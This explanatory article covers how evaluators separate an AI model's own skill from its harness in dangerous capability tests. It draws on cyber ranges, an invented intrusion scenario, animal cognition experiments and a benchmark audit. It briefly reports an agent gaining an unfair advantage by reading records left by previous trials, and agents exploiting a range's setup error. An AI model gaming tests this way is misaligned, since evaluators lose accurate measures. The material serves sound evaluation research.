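# Telling an AI Agent's Own Capability from Its Harness in Dangerous Capability Evaluations

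## What a harness is and how it can do the agent's work

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on its surroundings and adjusting to the results. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to text. The model cannot open a file or connect to a network by itself. Other software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, does that for it. Governments and AI companies test agents for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and often publish the results as findings about the model. But the results reflect the model and harness working together, and further experiments are needed to find out how much each contributed.

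### The model, the harness and the loop

"Model" here means the trained language model alone, with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The harness is all the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory, control flow and retries. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, and they divide H into six parts. An observation interface turns raw signals, such as terminal output, into a form the model can read. A context manager selects and formats the model's input. A control loop sets the order of steps, the retries and the stopping rule. An action interface converts the model's output into operations. A store keeps notes and files, and a verification layer checks, blocks or repairs what the agent does.

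These parts work in a cycle. The harness assembles a text containing the goal, the instructions, a description of the available tools and the history so far. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a network scanner. The model reads the text and writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness picks out the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the history. The model then reads the longer text and replies again, until it declares the task finished or the harness ends the run.

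Small details of a harness can determine whether an agent succeeds. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes a tool request with a stray comma. A strict harness records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the request and carries on, so the same output can lead to failure or success. Instructions also vary: one harness they examined has a prompt of about 200 words that fixes only an output format, while another has a prompt of about 2,000 words with worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. Memory matters most in long tasks, where a harness that discards the oldest text first can drop an early finding that the model needs later.

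Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which launches, records and grades the runs. The distinction is useful to people who build tests, but it matters less for interpreting a score, because either layer can change the result by giving the model instructions, tools, memory or another attempt. Below, "harness" therefore covers both layers.

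### What the evaluations measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attack networks or operate without human help. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra.

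Evaluators of offensive cyber skill rely heavily on two formats. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an agent a goal in such a network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work through many steps alone.

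Even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines, so results on the two can differ. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs. It finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range's builders had planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit one on their own.

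Autonomy evaluations test whether an agent can finish a long task without human intervention, and the task need not involve an attack. Guo and colleagues describe one measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a fixed probability of success.

### An invented run, step by step

Suppose an evaluator builds a range to imitate a small freight company. The goal is to obtain a payroll file from the finance server or any copy of it. The agent starts on an employee's workstation with that employee's login, a map of the company's six machines, a shell, a file for notes, and a tool named "move to this host". The agent gets three attempts. The first two fail, and the third goes as follows.

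| Stage | What the model chose | What a tool or fixed code executed | What the evaluator or an earlier attempt supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Fixed code scans the network and puts the results at the top of the model's input | The map and the employee's login |
| Picking a target | The document server, over the mail server | Nothing | Notes from two failed attempts; a line that an engineer added to the instructions, advising against the mail server |
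| Getting in | To call "move to this host" and name the document server | The tool tries a series of methods in a set order until one works, then returns "success" | The login, which the successful method needs |
| Searching | Which of several hundred files to open, including a maintenance log | The shell displays the files | A password in the log |
| Setback | To try the password on the finance server and, after a refusal, to look for a copy of the file on a backup machine that the log mentions | The shell submits each login and returns the reply | A machine with the name "payroll-backup" |
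| End | To copy the file | Fixed code recognises the file, announces success and stops the run | The check that identifies the right file |

The results sheet records only "network compromised, third attempt". The run contains no evidence that the model knows how to break into a server, because the tool got into the document server and returned a single word, so the model could not tell which method had worked. The model itself picked out the useful file from several hundred and changed its plan when the finance server refused the password. It is less clear that the change of plan was the model's own work, given the name of the backup machine.

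Two more terms describe what happened. "Move to this host" is a macro, a tool that carries out a whole multi-step task on one call. The employee's login is a privilege, meaning access or permission that the agent holds from the start, such as credentials, source code or a foothold inside a network. With these terms, the routes by which a harness or its test environment can produce success are:

- Fixed code makes a decision on which success depends, as when the scan ran before the model had written a word.
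- A macro performs a chain of steps that the model only has to request by name.
- Starting privileges remove a difficult stage of the task or narrow the search to a few options.
- A cue such as the name "payroll-backup", or an answer that has leaked into the environment or the training text, points to the solution.
- A success signal, feedback that an attempt has worked, combines with retries to let weak guesses accumulate until one of them succeeds.
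- Memory from earlier attempts, or help from a person, supplies knowledge that the model did not gain during the attempt that counted.

Real evaluations contain most of these ingredients, in very different amounts. *RangeFactory* (2026), a method for building simulated networks (ranges) in bulk, has three levels of prior information. The lowest gives the agent an entry address and an objective. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the services to target, their known flaws and the necessary credentials. Even with the richer information, the best of the four models tested failed on nearly half of the ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives every agent the same common attack tools, extra ones that the researchers chose from their own experience of testing networks, and short instructions for using them. It counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once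 in three attempts.

Some help is accidental. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents in Zero Energy were given only an objective, and began with network access but no credentials for the company's systems. But a setup error let them reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, as the designers had meant them to do. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, engineers found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by previous trials.

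### Two questions and two errors

People often use one score to judge both what a model can do and what it can do inside a particular system. The freight company run is reasonably good evidence about the second. This model, with this login, map, macro and number of attempts, can obtain the payroll file, and anyone using the same package against the same network would have reason to expect a similar result.

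The question about the model is harder even to state. Without a harness, a model only writes text, so "what the model can do" cannot mean what it does alone. A workable version of the question is which of the choices that success depended on came from the model, and whether it would choose as well with different software around it. Evaluators can answer part of this by replacing the model with a script and seeing whether the score falls. They also disagree about which of the two questions a safety threshold should be based on.

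Zhu and colleagues also distinguish the question of which model contributes more under a fixed harness from the question of which agent product performs best end to end. They want evaluators who compare models to hold the harness constant. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, similarly advises that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, but that assessing frontier capability requires the leading products. Holding the harness constant makes the ranking fairer, but every score still includes the harness's contribution. A second model in the freight range would also get into the document server through the macro, and both scores would overstate what the models could do without the macro.

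One error is to credit the model with the harness's work. Zhu and colleagues point out that reporting results from both a 200-word prompt and a 2,000-word prompt as "the model's tool-use score" attributes the quality of the prompt to the model. In a dangerous capability evaluation, this mistake can lead a developer to restrict a model for a skill it lacks. It can also draw attention away from the harness. If the model succeeded mainly because of a macro, a weaker model with the same macro may be nearly as dangerous, and safeguards on the stronger model will not reduce that danger.

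The opposite error is to miss a capability because the harness is poor. This happened on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on reproducing scientific results. On its hard version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% in a generalist harness and 42.2% in one named CORE-Agent, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. The leaderboard's page *Claude Code* gives 77.8% for the same model in Anthropic's own coding harness. The leaderboard team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, says they had already published the lower scores when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told them about the better harness. Anthropic puts the final figure at 95%, but that includes corrections to faulty grading. The rise from 42% to 78% probably better measures the harness's effect, provided that the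 leaderboard graded both runs the same way.

A gap that large is unusual. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI still judged that the harness affected overall performance more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark.

Evaluators usually guard against missing a capability through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. It warns that evaluations without effective elicitation may miss abilities that do not appear under default settings, or that the elicitation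 may overfit, with the evaluator adjusting prompts and tools to a particular set of tasks until the score no longer reflects performance elsewhere. Each improvement to a harness lowers the risk of underrating the model but also gives the harness another chance to do the model's work.

Both errors are possible with Zero Energy. The accidental head start may have made the range easier than its designers intended, and Zorz reports that AISI also noted that a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on the range every time. If it had the same harness and head start, those were not enough for success and the newer models must have added something, though the comparison doesn't show how much.

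### "Reasoning" in observable terms

In the cases that worry evaluators most, the model adds reasoning, which here means choosing and revising actions in ways that depend on the situation and carry over to new situations. Evaluators can test for this experimentally without making any claim about consciousness or inner experience.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. Guo and colleagues separate agents from fixed automation scripts because scripts do not revise their behaviour as observations change. Yet a simple program can revise its behaviour in a limited sense. The macro in the freight range tried another method whenever one failed, but it followed the same order whatever the network looked like and would have had nothing left to try once the list ran out. The models did more than this in AISI's account of Zero Energy, which Zorz quotes. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments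 to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. The account describes the models' conduct, so it fits the definition, and because there was no planted route, the models are less likely to have been following a trail that the builders had laid.

The setback in the freight range shows why a description of one run is still not enough to explain what the model did. The model may have gone to the backup machine because the log implied that a copy of the file was there, or because that was the only other machine with "payroll" in its name. To find out which, an evaluator could rename the machines, move the copy to one with an uninformative name and change the log to match. The model should then find the file only if it was using the log.

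## How comparative psychologists test simpler explanations

Renaming the machines in the freight range tests the two explanations of the agent's success against each other, because they predict different behaviour under the new names. Experimenters call this a control condition, a version of a test that differs in one respect chosen to distinguish between rival explanations.

Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds by experiment, have designed tests to distinguish between competing explanations of behaviour for more than a century. Animals cannot report how they solved a problem, and an impressive act can have a simple cause. The horse Clever Hans, for example, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that his owner gave unknowingly. The experimenter first lists the explanations that fit the behaviour observed so far, then looks for a condition in which they predict different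 behaviour, and tests the animal in that condition. Finding the condition is usually the hard part. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every condition, more trials will not distinguish between them.

### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced the behaviour, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Morgan had watched his dog discover by accident that it could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, and then slowly get better at it. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have taken it for insight.

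Morgan's canon still shapes the field. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009) observe in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* that researchers usually define animal intelligence by exclusion, as whatever remains once conditioning and inborn habits fail to explain the behaviour. Morgan conceded that simplicity does not make an explanation true. It is also unclear which explanation is simpler when the "lower" one needs a separate learned habit for every situation and the "higher" one needs a single principle. The canon guards only against wrongly granting an ability. In a dangerous capability evaluation, wrongly denying one can be just as harmful, so the canon is more useful for deciding which explanation to test first than for deciding which to believe.

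Some of these disputes also confuse two levels of description. Seed, Emery and Clayton cite the argument that "it learned an association" and "it worked out what its rival could see" can both be true, since learning an association can be how an animal works out what its rival can see. Similarly, "it only predicts text" may be a fair description of a language model's mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether the choice of the backup machine depended on the log.

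### The trap tube

The most widely used test of what animals understand about cause and effect involves a transparent tube with a trap in the middle. The experimenter puts food in the tube next to the trap, and the animal has to push it out with a stick. A stick inserted at the end farther from the food passes over the trap and pushes the food out of the tube, while a stick inserted at the nearer end pushes the food into the trap.

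*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports on four capuchins that had 140 trials each. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials. Rb might have known what a trap does, or might have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food, a rule that always works when the trap is central. When the experimenters moved the trap off centre so that the far end was the wrong one, Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials. A confused animal would have scored about 50%, so a score well below that is strong evidence that Rb was applying the distance rule.

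The results for chimpanzees were less clear. *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) found that two of five chimpanzees solved the original task and still succeeded when the trap was moved. One made a single error and the other made three in 30 trials. The researchers favoured the view that these two understood what the stick would do to the food. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) points out that the rule "push away from the trap" also works wherever the trap is.

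To test for that rule, experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and couldn't catch anything. They reasoned that an animal following the rule would keep avoiding the trap, while one that understood traps would no longer care which end it used. Reaux and Povinelli tried this with Megan, the only one of their four chimpanzees to solve the original task. Megan used the far end in 39 of 40 trials, and the researchers concluded that the chimpanzees did not understand how the trap worked.

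Adult humans do the same thing. Ten undergraduates had to push a chocolate out of similar tubes, and they avoided the working traps whenever a tube had a solution. When the traps were inverted and the chocolate was nearer one end, they still pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials. When the chocolate was halfway along, they pushed from each end equally often. Apparently they preferred to push the chocolate the shorter distance, which has nothing to do with traps. Megan's food was also nearer one end.

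A result favours an explanation only if it is more probable under that explanation than under its rivals. The students understood traps and chose the far end 90% of the time, and an animal following the rule "push away from the trap" would choose it nearly always, so the choice hardly distinguishes the two explanations. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, conclude that errors on the inverted tube cannot confirm a lack of causal understanding. The errors also don't show that Megan had any. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, attribute the problem to the task's design, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap and so has no reason to stop. They add that the opposite result would also be hard to interpret, because an animal that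 starts choosing at random may only have lost the cue it was relying on.

In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006) made four designs of a tube with two traps, in which a bird that followed the wrong rule would lose the food. They tested eight rooks, members of the crow family that do not normally use tools in the wild, by having them pull food along the tube.

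| Design | The two traps | Change to the tube | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One has a black disc at the bottom and catches food; the other has a disc at the top, and food slides across it | None | Pull away from the bottom disc |
| B | One has a disc at the bottom; the other has no disc, and food falls through it | None | Pull away from the bottom disc |
| C | One has a disc at the top; the other has no disc | Plugs block both ends | Pull away from the top disc, so that the food drops out |
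| D | The same as in C | The tube rests on the shelf, so food that falls through is lost | Pull towards the top disc, so that the food slides out at the end |

Seven rooks learned their first design, A or B, in 30 to 140 trials and then solved the other immediately. They could have done so by following a rule to avoid the bottom disc. Designs C and D are transfer tests, new versions of a task in which the principle still works but the learned routine or surface cue does not. The top disc is familiar from design A, but C and D require opposite responses to it, so no fixed reaction to it can solve both. In 20 trials of each, six rooks scored at chance and one female solved both.

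One bird out of eight is weak evidence, and the experimenters acknowledged that the bird may have abstracted a rule without understanding any forces. Later work with chimpanzees by Seed, Hanus and Call adds a little more. One chimpanzee also passed versions of both C and D. Chimpanzees with experience of the task then quickly solved a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material, while all but one of the inexperienced animals failed to solve it within 150 trials. The experienced animals had evidently learned something besides the first apparatus's appearance.

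Povinelli and Henley (2020) reject the reasoning behind such tests. They argue that researchers assume a new task is similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only higher-order reasoning could solve it. They say nobody has a principled way to strike this balance. In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020), Povinelli doubts that the field can currently determine whether animals engage in higher-order thinking at all. The objection is serious for claims that a rook reasons about gravity, but it matters less for the definition of reasoning adopted above, which requires choices to depend on the situation and carry over to new ones. Whatever produced its choices, the successful rook met that standard to some degree.

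### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until it can reach the water. In the laboratory version, the bird is given a tube of water, with food floating too low for its beak to reach, and a set of objects to drop in. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, tested wild-caught New Caledonian crows, which make stick tools but do not use stones as tools in the wild. None of the first four birds dropped a stone unprompted. The crows learned to do it after seeing stones fall in by accident about a dozen times on average.

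The four crows that went on to the choice tests then had 20 trials with large and small stones, and together they dropped only eight small ones. Two of them picked up a small stone and discarded it before they had seen how a small stone affected the water. They did less well at choosing between a tube of water and a tube of sand, dropping 61% of their stones into the water in the first five trials.

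A simpler explanation is associative learning, which in its basic form strengthens a link between a cue and a reward that regularly occur together, whatever the reason they do. Large stones had preceded food, so the crows might have learned to favour them without understanding what they did to the water. Taylor and colleagues tested this by making the link arbitrary. Three of the crows searched for food in one of two identical tubes, with a large stone always in front of the baited tube and a small one in front of the empty tube. The large stone always indicated where the food was but played no part in getting it. If association explained the earlier result, the crows should have favoured the large stone from the start, or at least learned to do so as quickly as before. They chose it in 46% of 20 trials, compared with 88% of their first 20 drops in the water task.

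In a parallel search task, a water-filled tube marked the food and a sand-filled tube marked the empty place. The crows chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 58% for stone dropping, so there was no overall difference between the tasks to explain. One crow had strongly preferred to drop stones into water, but another had preferred sand.

Other species also do better with causal cues than with arbitrary ones. Seed, Hanus and Call describe an experiment in which six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between food tied to an intact string and food tied to a broken one. Eight of the twelve solved it. In a second version, the experimenters covered the middle of the strings with a lid and stuck an intact and a broken string on top, in matching positions. Half of the apes received this version first. The gap looked much the same and predicted the food just as well, but no ape learned to use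 it in 100 trials. *What happened?* (2021) compared preschool children with capuchins. The monkeys learned to find a reward from physical traces but remained at chance when the link was arbitrary.

These results count against the idea that the animals learn any reliable cue at the same speed. A defender of associative learning can reply that this was never a realistic version of the theory, since natural selection may have prepared animals to notice the features that usually matter, such as size or a gap, in the settings where they usually matter. The stone task and the search task also differ in more than the causal link. Every stone that lands in water moves the food visibly closer, so a crow can repeat whatever brings food nearer, whereas a search gives one result per trial. Jelbert and colleagues cite an experiment with Eurasian jays in which each stone moved the food towards the bird,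 but in an apparatus with no natural causal link. The jays did less well than with water, so feedback alone does not seem to be enough to explain their success there.

A preference for handling certain objects is harder to rule out. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, note that crows may choose solid objects over hollow ones because the solid ones look more like familiar stones. They offered both kinds, equal in weight, to crows that had to tip a platform, which either kind could do. A crow that understands displacement should prefer solid objects in water but has no reason to prefer them on the platform. The researchers concluded that their results call the earlier object choices into question. Taylor and colleagues had claimed only that something beyond simple association was involved, and left open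 what it was.

### Patterns of error

In both the trap tube and the water tube, several different processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this the many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). More tests of success do not necessarily help, because each new success may also have several possible causes. They recommend signature testing, in which researchers look for the characteristic errors, biases and limits of a process, because two processes with the same score on a task may still fail on different versions of it.

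Jelbert and colleagues used six water tasks in this way. Their crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. They did not take account of a tube's width, and they failed the U-tube task, in which food floats in a narrow central tube and stones fit only into two wider tubes on either side. A hidden pipe connects one of the wider tubes to the centre, and coloured marks show which. An animal that learns only by association ought to manage this, since the colour is reliable and the food rises at once. An animal that expects a stone to raise only the water it falls into may be confused. Jays also failed, whereas most eight-year-old children succeeded, usually by learning which tube was the right one. The birds' failure was evidence against a purely associative explanation of their successes.

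Logan and colleagues then changed the layout. The wide tubes had stood about 15 cm apart, half the distance used in the other two-tube tasks. When they used the usual spacing and gave each wide tube its own food tube, they recorded the first success on the U-tube task by a non-human animal. They found no evidence that the crows had inferred the hidden pipe. The earlier failure may therefore have been due more to the spacing than to what the birds understood about water, which shows why researchers need controls when interpreting error patterns as well as successes.

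In an agent evaluation, the record of a run can show such patterns. The macro in the freight range tries its methods in the same order on every machine, so its failures should look alike whatever the network contains. If the model is working from the maintenance log, it should make more mistakes when the log is ambiguous, and the names of the machines should have little effect.

### Bringing the methods to AI

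Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, propose that AI researchers adopt these methods because tests built for humans can make a machine look either more or less capable than it is. They compare language models that do badly at sums with long numbers to dogs that seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object until researchers found that the moving container used in the test was distracting them. A model receives text in chunks, which often divide long numbers awkwardly, and performance improves greatly when researchers reduce that problem. Image-recognition systems can instead look more capable than they are. Systems that rival humans can fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to see, which suggests that they rely on superficial features.

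In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) present a simulated arena with walls, ramps, movable boxes and food, and 300 tests inspired by animal research. They take three principles from that research: the subject must already have the basic abilities that the task presupposes, success must require the skill under study, and the experimenter must remove or control every other route to success. For an AI agent, the first principle means checking that the model can format a tool request before drawing conclusions from a failure. The third means treating a macro or a starting login as another route to success. Beyret and colleagues also kept the tests secret until their competition ended, so that entrants could not train on them.

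*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. A striking excerpt from an AI agent's record, such as one where the agent seems to form a hypothesis, is open to the same criticism until someone runs a control.

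The comparison with animals has limits, some of which favour the evaluator. An animal learns from each trial, and experimenters cannot undo this. By the time the crows searched for food beside a large stone, they had already been through six stone-dropping experiments. A model's weights stay fixed during a test, so an evaluator who also clears the harness's notes and files can give every condition to a fresh copy and repeat each one hundreds of times. But hundreds of runs of one model on one range are still observations of one subject on one problem, so they measure how reliably the model succeeds there and give little information about how it would do on a different network. An evaluator can also remove the model and leave the rest of the system running, which has no real counterpart in animal research.

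A more serious problem is that a model may have read accounts of thousands of network intrusions, and of the trap tube as well, whereas dropping stones into water was new to the crows. Povinelli and Henley's complaint therefore applies more strongly to models, because an evaluator can seldom know how closely a "new" range resembles something in the training text. The arbitrary-link control is also less useful with models. It works with crows and apes because they find arbitrary cues hard to learn, but not every subject does. Seed, Hanus and Call describe a version of the trap task in which a cover lay over the traps and barriers, and stickers marked their positions. None of the eight four-and-a-half-year-olds succeeded, but half of the sixteen six-and-a-half-year-olds did. A language model, trained on text in which most symbols are arbitrary, may learn such a cue at once, so equal scores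 on the causal and arbitrary versions would not show that it was merely associating. Pairs of tasks like designs C and D are more promising, because the same cue requires opposite actions and the subject has to take the rest of the situation into account.

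## Running the harness without a model

The most direct way to find out how much of a score comes from the harness is to run the harness without the model. The harness still needs a reply at every step, so the evaluator scripts the replies, picks them at random, or leaves them empty. The resulting score is the no-model baseline. If the score with the model is close to this baseline, it is poor evidence that the model has the ability being tested.

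### What each substitute rules out

In the freight company range, where the agent had to obtain a payroll file, a do-nothing agent should score zero. Fixed code would scan the network at the start, but nothing would open a file afterwards. A score above zero would mean the success check was faulty or the network counted as compromised before the agent acted.

An agent that chose at random among the valid actions would often get into the document server, because the macro carries out the break-in and there are only five other machines to name. But it would seldom open the right log among several hundred files and then try the password in the right place. Its score measures how much an agent can achieve by luck once the harness has narrowed the options.

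A script could do much better by calling "move to this host" on each machine in turn, opening every file, and trying any string that follows the word "password" as a login everywhere. That would probably produce the payroll file. In the original run, the model picked one useful file out of several hundred, but a script that opens all of them doesn't need to pick. If the script succeeded, it would show that the task can be finished without such a choice, so finishing it is weak evidence of the ability to choose. It wouldn't prove that the model chose badly or by accident.

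The significance of a script's success depends on what its author knew. A script with the right route written into it will always succeed, which shows only that the task has a solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such a script, called an oracle solver, to check that a task works as intended. A script meant for comparison with the model should use only the information the agent receives at the start, and ideally its author should finish it before seeing the network.

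### The ComtradeBench audit

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent's task is to collect trade records from a simulated online service, which delivers them a page at a time, sometimes returns an error, repeats some records and mixes in rows of totals. A correct submission contains every record once and no totals.

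Two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard. A script with no language model scored 96.8. On one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, unrelated models of very different sizes, received identical scores on every run.

The harness caused the ties. It retried after errors, moved on to the next page, removed duplicates and totals, and assembled and submitted the result. The benchmark's designers had added the faults to test exactly these decisions. The model filled in a few slots in a template, such as which query to run and when to stop asking for pages.

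Separately, the scorer never compared the agent's records with the correct ones. It checked the number of rows against the number the agent reported, and it gave credit for a log that mentioned retries. On a scale from 0 to 1, invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

To describe the problem in general terms, the researchers write a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), the score of model m in harness c under scorer j. A leaderboard reports S(m, c₀, j₀) for one fixed harness c₀ and one fixed scorer j₀, and people read the result as a property of m. They state two propositions about when this is justified:

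- If the harness makes every decision on which success depends, and the scorer looks only at the form of the submission, then any two models that fill in the template equivalently get the same score. No analysis of the leaderboard can then reveal anything about the models.
- If the model makes all of those decisions, and the score always rises with the true quality of the work, then any difference in score between two models that face the same faults reflects a difference in their behaviour.

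Whether the model or the harness makes a given choice on which success depends is a matter of decision ownership. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that a test claims to measure, and D_model the set that its harness leaves to the model. The audit's condition for reading a score as a capability of the model is

D_claimed ⊆ D_model,

which means that every decision in the first set must also be in the second. When a test fails this condition, the evaluator can either hand the missing decisions back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The freight range fails it if the claim is that the model can break into servers, because the macro decided how to get in.

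### Handing the decisions back

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared three versions of the harness, which leave progressively more to the model.

| Level | What the harness does | What the model decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches all pages, removes duplicates and totals, submits | Which query to run and when to stop | All models tied |
| L1 | Fetches the pages in order and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error | No model ever skipped, and each retrieved about 83% of the records |
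| L2 | Passes the model's requests to the service | Everything, including writing out each record and submitting | Average scores ran from 0.000 to 0.974 |

To see which change mattered, they then used a two-by-two design, changing the harness and the scorer separately and together. Seven models attempted the task with duplicate records five times in L0 and five times in L2, and both scorers graded every attempt. The new scorer uses F₁, which equals 1 only for a perfect submission and combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted.

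| Harness and model | Original scorer | New scorer (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| L2, GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| L2, GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| L2, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scorer did not break the ties. In L0 all seven models submitted the same files, so even a perfect scorer could not have told them apart. Changing only the harness did separate the models, but the original scorer still gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records, and it marked GPT-5 down by almost a quarter even though its data was flawless. The researchers conclude that a valid measurement needs both changes. Their figures also suggest that the harness should be fixed first,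 since no scorer can recover a difference that the harness has removed.

In a larger test of eight models on five tasks, L2 also showed how reliable each model was. GPT-4o averaged 0.805 but scored zero in some runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 and never fell below 0.787. A leaderboard on which every model scores 97.5 hides this difference, which matters for a system that has to work without supervision.

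L2 also distorts the results, because handing every decision to a model can make it look worse than it is. The model must write out every record again to submit it, and weak models fail at this. Llama had retrieved most of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so its zero does not measure how well it handles errors. On a task with 750 records, the limit on output length made a good score impossible for any model, and the researchers left that task out of the main results.

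The audit covers one artificial data-extraction benchmark, and the two-by-two comparison used a single task from it. The results show that a harness can do all the work that a benchmark measures, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### A decision must vary and must matter

At level L1, the model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error. The models never skipped in 120 runs. Retrying carried no penalty, so they had no reason to skip, and a script that always retries would have behaved identically. The test therefore could not measure how well the models made this decision.

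Zhang, Motaali and colleagues therefore add two requirements. If A is the action that the model chooses and Y is the outcome, the test needs

Var(A) > 0 and E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]

for at least one pair of actions a₁ and a₂. The first part says that the choice must vary from run to run, and the second that the average outcome must depend on it. More runs cannot repair a test that fails either part.

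Their follow-up experiment met the first requirement but not the second. Agents had eight requests to fetch five pages. In the harsher condition, errors became more frequent as the agent succeeded, and the agent lost three of its requests partway through. In the other condition, errors occurred at the same average rate and the limit stayed at eight. This time the three models tested skipped 38 times in 120 runs. Each retrieved 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points less in the harsher condition, although Claude's drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

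A script that always retried lost 9.6 points, more than any of the models, and a script with a simple rule about the remaining allowance produced the same summary figures as GPT-5. The results therefore can't be taken as a finding about how models cope with mounting pressure. With five requests left for five pages, every error lost the agent one page, whether it retried or skipped. When the researchers left four requests to spare, the loss almost disappeared, because no choice the agent made could exhaust the allowance. Choosing to retry or skip could separate one model from another only between these extremes. The researchers recommend running the scripts first, which would have revealed the problem before anyone paid to run a model.

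### Agents that do nothing or choose at random

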